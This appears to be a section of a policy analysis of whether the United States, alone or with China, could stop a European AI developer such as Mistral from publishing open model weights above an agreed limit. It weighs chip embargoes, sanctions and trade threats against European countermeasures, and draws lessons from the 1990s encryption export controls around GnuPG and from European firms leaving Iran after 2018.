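The administration has hesitated to use these powers even against Chinese developers. An interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but officials held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By July 2026, Kessler's bureau had gone nine months without adding anyone to the Entity List, its longest pause since 2008. Sanctioning a prominent French company would cause a dispute with an ally and trap nine American investors' money.

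### Tariffs and security guarantees

Washington could press European governments to stop the developer by threatening tariffs, which few finance ministers would accept for the sake of one model. The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year. An extra ten-point tariff on all of them would come to about €50 billion, or 50 times Mistral's revenue target for 2026.

The size of the threat also makes it less believable, because American importers would pay the tariff and pass part of the cost on to their customers. In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland and dropped the threat within a week. The Supreme Court ruled the next month that the 1977 emergency-powers law does not authorise tariffs. Other trade laws do, but some require an investigation first, which could take longer than the developer needs to publish the model.

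A narrower trade measure is more plausible. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office named Mistral among several European companies that could face fees or restrictions in a dispute over EU digital rules. The office could make a similar threat over open weights without targeting unrelated exports such as French wine or German cars.

US threats to withdraw military protection would frighten Poland and the Baltic states more than France, which has its own nuclear weapons. But Poland and the Baltic states have no legal power to stop a release in Paris, so the United States would risk a military alliance to get them to lobby the French government.

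### A developer with 3,800 chips and a finished model

Suppose a French company owns 3,800 Nvidia chips, as Mistral did for Large 4. It has just trained a model above the release limit and will publish the weights in three weeks. The US government learns of the plan on the first day and uses every power it has to stop the release.

On day two, Nvidia stops all deliveries. The release date doesn't change, because the European company needs only a few of the chips it already has to finish testing. On day four, American cloud companies close its accounts, and it moves its public preview to its own servers. On day seven, the United States adds it to the Entity List, and it loses its supply of spare parts. On day ten, Hugging Face agrees to refuse the model files, and the company's engineers prepare a BitTorrent link.

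On day 14, the US Treasury imposes sanctions. The company's bank freezes its accounts, and the company's American employees have to resign. The directors may well give up at this point. If they don't, someone with the model file and an internet connection can still publish it on day 21. Only the French state could lawfully enter the building to stop them.

The embargo would have a larger effect later. If the company had planned to add 13,800 chips, it would have only its existing 3,800 instead of 17,600, so a training run that would have taken two months would take more than nine.

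The company could still make progress. If one chip in ten failed each year and it couldn't replace any, about 2,770 would be working after three years. Barnett's slowest estimate is that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would then take about 4 × 10^25. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed for Large 4, the remaining chips could do that in about five months. An embargo might therefore keep Europe below a limit that rose with the frontier, but it probably couldn't keep a determined developer below a fixed limit for many years.

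### How Europe could respond

Europe's strongest leverage is ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. TSMC uses these machines to make Nvidia's chips. The Dutch government could delay shipments of new machines or spare parts, which would eventually leave the American AI industry short of chips.

Like an American chip embargo, that reply would work slowly, because TSMC would keep running the machines it already has and a shortage would take months or years to develop. The shortage would also reduce the supply of chips that Mistral wants to buy. ASML makes important components in San Diego, and Washington could cut those off in return. ASML would dislike both measures. It owns part of Mistral, but it earns far more from chipmakers that supply American companies.

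The EU could instead restrict American companies' access to its market of about 450 million people. A 2023 law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, lets the EU answer economic threats with tariffs or limits on services, public contracts and intellectual property. Most EU governments would have to agree that the United States was using coercion, and the procedure can take half a year. By then the developer would have published the model or given up, so the law would be more useful as a warning before the dispute began.

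Losing one European customer would barely affect Nvidia's sales, which exceed $200 billion a year. Mistral's whole loan for 13,800 chips was $830 million. But Nvidia hopes to supply the EU's planned gigafactories, which would need far more chips. If a dispute over Mistral persuaded the gigafactories' backers to buy fewer American chips, Nvidia would have good reason to complain to the White House.

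European buyers couldn't replace Nvidia quickly. AMD is also American, and a European design made by TSMC or Samsung would still fall under the foreign direct product rule. Kilo estimates that an independent European supply chain would take seven to ten years to build. American pressure would speed up that work, but the benefit would go mostly to developers in the 2030s. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

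### Pressure from China

China would also want the limit kept, so Europe could not turn to Huawei for AI chips. Huawei's chips don't depend on Washington's permission, but Beijing would have no reason to let the company supply a developer that was undermining the deal.

China's best-known source of leverage is its control of rare earths, metals used in electric motors, wind turbines and chipmaking equipment. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced that even some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths would need licences, much like the American rule on foreign-made chips. It suspended the requirement a month later as part of a truce with Washington.

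China has already cut off supplies to change a European government's decision. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China stopped exports from the company's Chinese plant. Carmakers warned that they might have to halt production, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. China could threaten German carmakers' supplies in the same way to stop the release of a French model, so that Germany would press France to withhold it.

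China is adding to the exports it can delay. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that 40 more products, including some related to AI, will need registration before export. Like American tariffs, these measures would put pressure on governments. They would also give European companies a reason to find suppliers outside China.

### Whether threats would be enough

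Britain's treatment of Huawei suggests that European governments respond more to restrictions than to warnings. In January 2020 Britain allowed the Chinese company a limited part in its 5G networks despite American threats to share less intelligence. In May the United States restricted the chips Huawei could get, and two months later Britain banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment. British officials explained that the restrictions had made the company's future products harder to trust.

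Warnings have not stopped Moonshot either. In July 2026, days before the company planned to release Kimi K3's weights, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some listings seemed certain. None had followed by mid-October, and by November Moonshot had the strongest open model on Artificial Analysis's list. But Moonshot was used to American restrictions and had its own government's support.

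Mistral is easier to threaten. It needs American chips for almost all its planned growth, its customers chose it for reliability, and it could earn good money from a private licence without breaking the limit. If American officials told it privately that publication would end its chip supply, it would probably withhold the weights. A licence condition agreed when it bought the chips would be more convincing than a threat made three weeks before release.

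Public US threats could make Mistral more likely to release the models, because French ministers might feel obliged to defend the company and its directors would find it embarrassing to give in. The French government could also promise to replace some of the business Mistral lost.

The threat would be weakest against a publisher that didn't expect to need more American chips soon. That might include a public institute with time on an existing supercomputer, or a start-up whose backer wanted one famous release. To stop a release, Washington would have to persuade the government that owned the supercomputer, or find the start-up before it finished training.

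## What encryption software and the Iran sanctions suggest

In two earlier disputes, the United States tried to stop Europeans from doing things that European law allowed, with opposite results. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption, but programmers elsewhere wrote and published their own. After 2018 it threatened companies that traded with Iran, and most large European ones stopped doing business there, although EU law forbade them to comply with the US sanctions. An open-weight model above the release limit would spread like the encryption software, but its maker could have as much to lose as the companies that traded with Iran.

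### How a German programmer replaced PGP

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The strength of a well-designed system depends on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Until 1996 American law treated most encryption products as munitions, and exporters needed a licence for each customer. Officials approved weak products more readily, and from 1992 companies could get quick approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau (2005) estimate in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

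PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, used much longer keys. Copies soon reached other countries, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for illegal export until they dropped the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book. The government didn't try to stop the book, so people abroad could scan the pages and turn them back into software.

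But PGP's licence restricted commercial use, and patents covered some of its methods. Two important American patents on public-key encryption expired in 1997, which made a free replacement possible. That September Richard Stallman, founder of the GNU free-software project, asked programmers at a meeting in Aachen to write one. Koch (2007), in *GnuPG's 10th birthday*, recalls Stallman explaining that US export law kept Americans from doing the work, even if they lived abroad, so Europeans were uniquely placed to help.

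Werner Koch, a German programmer who wanted a new project, released a barely working version of GnuPG, the GNU Privacy Guard, about three months later, on 20 December 1997. Other programmers soon contributed code, and the first full version followed on 7 September 1999.

### The 1998 Wassenaar rules

While Koch was working on GnuPG, the United States was trying to get other countries to adopt stricter controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that then had 33 members. Wassenaar's rules covered encryption of any strength but exempted mass-market software and software "in the public domain". Some members, including the United States and France, did not apply that exemption to encryption.

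In December 1998 the members agreed on new limits:

- Ordinary encryption products needed no licence if their keys were 56 bits or shorter.
- Mass-market products needed none up to 64 bits. This limit would lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew it.
- Public-domain software remained exempt, whatever the length of its keys.

These key lengths apply to symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. Other methods had separate limits.

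The American and German governments each presented the result as a success. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the 64-bit limit as closing a loophole, since mass-market software had previously been exempt at any strength. In a press release translated in Kuner's *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), the German economics ministry emphasised that the new rules freed many weaker products. It also noted that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for products with key recovery, which lets a third party obtain the key. Kuner identifies those states as the United States.

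The public-domain exemption mattered most for GnuPG. *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998*, an extract compiled by Electronic Frontiers Australia, quotes the exemption as covering software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", even if it was copyrighted. GnuPG's licence let anyone copy, change and pass on the program, so it appeared to qualify, although it included Triple DES, an encryption method with an effective key length of at least 112 bits. The GNU Project had prepared for new restrictions on free software, but after reading the text it concluded that this was probably a false alarm. EU law on dual-use goods still contains a similar exemption.

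American officials saw the weakness in these rules. In May 1999 Attorney General Janet Reno wrote to the German justice minister, Herta Däubler-Gmelin, that distribution over the internet would make Wassenaar's controls "immaterial" unless governments dealt with it. Telepolis' *USA urges ban on encryption products over the Internet* published the letter and quoted Hubertus Soquat, an adviser at the economics ministry, who said Germany could not meet such a demand because its policy rested on the free availability of encryption.

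Reno asked for further discussions and made no threat. The episode therefore shows that Germany could refuse an American request, but not that it would have held out against sanctions.

### Why the economics ministry paid for GnuPG

The German cabinet settled its encryption policy a few days after Reno's letter. Its *Key Elements of Germany's Encryption Policy* (1999) promised to encourage the use of encryption and not to restrict it, partly to protect company secrets. Ministers also considered German manufacturers' ability to produce strong encryption "indispensable" for national security. They acknowledged that criminals would use encryption too, but noted that this had not yet caused serious problems for prosecutors. The ministries were to report again after two years.

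GnuPG suited this policy because it was German and anyone could inspect its code. The German Unix User Group's *A project to improve and commercialize GnuPG, the GNU Privacy Guard* (1999) described PGP as inadequate because American export rules made it unsuitable for many uses abroad, its published source code was incomplete, and its then-current versions supported some form of third-party access to keys.

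Germany's economics ministry planned to give the GnuPG project 250,000 marks, about €128,000, according to InternetNews' *German Ministry Donates to GNU Project*. At the time, GnuPG ran mainly on Unix systems and suited experienced users. The project would adapt it for other systems, including Microsoft Windows, and add a graphical interface and a handbook. In 2002 the ministry gave away the resulting package at CeBIT, a large computer fair in Hanover. Koch (2003) explained in *No more financial support for GnuPG* that the ministry ended direct funding the next year because it wanted to encourage competition instead of financing a few projects.

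Koch had already published a full version without the ministry's money, and the grant then made the software easier for ordinary people to use. A European government could similarly leave the first release of an open-weight model to its developer and support the model afterwards, when a ban would achieve little.

### Why Washington relaxed its rules

On 16 September 1999, nine days after the full version of GnuPG appeared, the Clinton administration announced that it would remove most of its export controls on encryption. Under the new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, American companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere after a technical review. People who published open-source encryption code didn't need a review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) required them only to send officials the web address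 or a copy of the code. Americans could now contribute to GnuPG, and one of its most active developers joined in 2001.

Koch believes that Germany's refusal left the United States with no choice. The timing makes it unlikely that GnuPG itself had much influence, but it was one of many foreign products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 from 35 countries, 22 percent more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. One German company, Brokat, had won half the European market for internet banking software after offering banks better encryption than American browsers could. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the survey, which counted products rather than users. The Bureau of Export Administration maintained in 2001 that a core group of companies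 still supplied much of the world's encryption.

Foreign competition had not been enough to change American policy earlier. Researchers had been counting foreign encryption products since 1993, but in 1996 President Clinton declared that exports could harm national security even when comparable products were available abroad, and he exempted encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability. The controls lasted more than another three years.

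Historians of the dispute treat foreign availability as one cause among several. Diffie and Landau emphasize the internet most, because it created demand for encryption and made software harder to control. They also credit open-source development, a court challenge on free-speech grounds and the US military's wish to buy ordinary commercial products. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, wanted Silicon Valley's support. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* adds that a bill to relax the controls had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives. Both accounts come from critics of the controls.

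Officials denied they had given in to industry. At the White House (1999) briefing on the new policy, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said his department had written the first draft because it felt the problem more intensely than anyone else in the country. He later added that the old rules were so complex that they led to mistakes and security risks. Commerce Secretary William Daley did mention changes in the market.

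European policy had its clearest effect in 2000. American companies worried that the EU would let encryption move freely among its members and close partners, and the Clinton administration promised in its January rule that US exporters would not be at a disadvantage if that happened. EU ministers agreed to the change in June. On 17 July the administration announced similar freedom for American exports to the EU and eight other countries.

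So foreign products probably mattered most because they made the controls expensive for American companies, which then lobbied Congress. A European open-weight model would create less of that pressure. American software companies in the 1990s wanted to sell the same kind of product as their foreign rivals, but the leading American AI companies already keep their best weights private, and some might prefer the US government to stop a European release. Others, such as Nvidia and Meta, would probably lobby to lift the limit. Judging by the encryption dispute, they could take years to succeed.

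### Why European companies left Iran

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and European companies began to return to Iran. On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the agreement. He gave foreign companies 90 or 180 days, depending on the industry, to wind down their business there.

Trump was restoring secondary sanctions, which can cut foreigners off from American customers, suppliers and banks. A French company could obey every French law and still lose the ability to make payments in dollars. Banks already knew the danger, because in 2014 BNP Paribas had agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling transactions that violated American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

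The EU responded by updating its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The update took effect on 7 August 2018, the day the first American sanctions returned. It forbade EU companies to comply with the listed sanctions unless the European Commission gave permission. It also let companies sue for losses the sanctions caused, and stopped courts in the EU from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. On 7 August, Daimler also announced that it had halted its activities in Iran.

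Total, the French oil company, had already explained in unusual detail why it would leave Iran unless the United States exempted it from sanctions. It held 50.1 percent of a gas project worth nearly $5 billion, but by May 2018 it had spent less than €40 million on the project. It had more than $10 billion invested in the United States. American banks took part in over 90 percent of its financing, and American shareholders owned more than 30 percent of the company. Washington gave it no exemption, and Iran's oil minister confirmed in August that Total had left.

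Companies that did less business in the United States also pulled out of Iran. PSA, the maker of Peugeot cars, sold about 445,000 vehicles in Iran in 2017 and none in the United States, though it hoped to return to the American market. It began suspending its Iranian joint ventures in June 2018. Siemens stopped taking new orders from Iran. Airbus delivered only three of the 100 aircraft that Iran Air had ordered, because its planes contained American parts and Washington revoked the export licences.

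Even the European Investment Bank, which belongs to the EU's member states, refused to help. The Commission wanted it to be able to finance projects in Iran, but the bank's president, Werner Hoyer, said this would endanger its business because it raises money on international markets, including in the United States.

### What the blocking statute and INSTEX achieved

The blocking statute was hard to enforce because a company can leave a country for many reasons. A company risked a penalty in Europe if it openly left Iran because of the sanctions, but was much safer if it blamed poor business prospects. In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Telekom Deutschland's cancellation of its contracts with an Iranian bank, Bank Melli. It held that if the evidence suggested a company was obeying the sanctions, the company had to prove it had another reason for cancelling. But judges also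 had to consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses, and Telekom's parent earned about half its revenue in the United States.

On 31 January 2019, France, Germany and the United Kingdom created INSTEX, a company based in Paris, to try to solve the payment problem. Suppose a German company sold medicine to Iran while an Italian company bought Iranian pistachios. INSTEX would have the Italian buyer pay the German seller, and a partner organisation in Iran would have the Iranian medicine buyer pay the pistachio farmer. No money would need to cross the Iranian border or pass through an American bank.

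This worked only if Europeans bought about as much from Iran as they sold to it. They had mostly bought oil, and those purchases had almost stopped. Washington had given Italy and Greece six-month exemptions to keep buying Iranian oil, but refiners there did not use them. INSTEX completed its first transaction, a delivery of medical goods reportedly worth about €500,000, in March 2020. It never completed another, and its shareholders decided in 2023 to close it.

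EU trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Imports fell from roughly €10 billion to less than €1 billion. Exports fell by more than half but did not stop, partly because the sanctions exempted food and medicine and because some smaller companies with little American business stayed.

The EU could add an American ban on publishing weights to its blocking statute, which forbids companies to obey the foreign laws it lists. The 2018 update took about two months. Mistral would then break EU law if it withheld a model to obey Washington. But the statute can't force a company to publish a model, and Mistral could say it expected to earn more from private licences, which might well be true.

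### How open weights compare

| | Encryption software | Trade with Iran | An open-weight model above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the product | Low: one programmer wrote the first version of GnuPG in about three months | High for large projects, such as Total's gas field | Probably at least $20 million in computing, plus salaries and failed experiments |
| Dependence on American inputs | Little beyond ordinary computers and published ideas | Dollar payments and, for some goods, American parts | High for training, very low for publication |
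| Is one publication enough? | Yes, for that version | No, trade needs repeated deliveries and payments | Yes, for that model |
| American business the maker could lose | None that mattered for Koch | A great deal for Total, less for PSA | A great deal for Mistral, less for a university |

Training is so expensive that far fewer people can produce an open-weight model than an encryption program. The computing for Mistral Large 4 would have cost about 150 times the German ministry's grant to GnuPG, before adjusting for inflation. Any skilled programmer who heard Stallman ask for help in Aachen could have started work that evening, but hardly anyone in Europe could replace Mistral so quickly.

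AI models also differ from GnuPG and Airbus aircraft in when they depend on American inputs. GnuPG used encryption methods that Americans had helped to invent, but Koch could learn them from publications, and export controls could not take that knowledge back. A developer needs American chips to train a large model, but once training is over, the finished weights are as independent of American suppliers as Koch's code was. Airbus's sales to Iran remained dependent on the United States because each new aircraft contained American parts and needed a licence.

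Publishing encryption software or model weights even once has lasting effects. In the Iran trade, by contrast, Washington could stop the next shipment even after failing to stop the last one. Although GnuPG needed years of maintenance and a published model would also become outdated, people other than the original developers could maintain either. A model that could help with a serious attack would also keep that ability after its developer stopped working on it.

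The maker's American interests are the main reason to doubt that an open-weight release would turn out as GnuPG did. Koch was one programmer with no large company to protect. Mistral has American shareholders and needs American chips, which puts it closer to Total's position, and PSA's departure suggests that even the hope of future American business can deter a company. A university or a small start-up would be closer to Koch's position, if it could afford to train the model. The European Investment Bank's refusal suggests that public ownership alone would not protect a publisher that depended on American money.

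Total, however, could still leave Iran after the US threatened it, and its departure gave Washington what it wanted. A developer that had already published a model could not undo the release by giving in. The Iran sanctions are therefore good evidence of how a large company would respond to a credible threat before publication, but they offer little evidence that sanctions would help afterwards.

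### China on Washington's side

Neither episode shows what would happen if the United States and China worked together. China was not a member of Wassenaar and had no part in the American campaign against foreign encryption. It opposed the sanctions on Iran and became the main buyer of Iranian oil. A Chinese state company took over Total's share of the gas project, though it also withdrew in 2019.

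If the US and China agreed to withhold models, China would instead add to the pressure on Europe. European governments could not present a release simply as resistance to American control.

China's participation would also make each European release more important. In 1999 Washington would have gained little by stopping GnuPG, because people could turn to hundreds of other foreign encryption products. A European model above the limit might have no substitutes, so the United States and China would have a stronger reason to stop it than Washington had to stop GnuPG.
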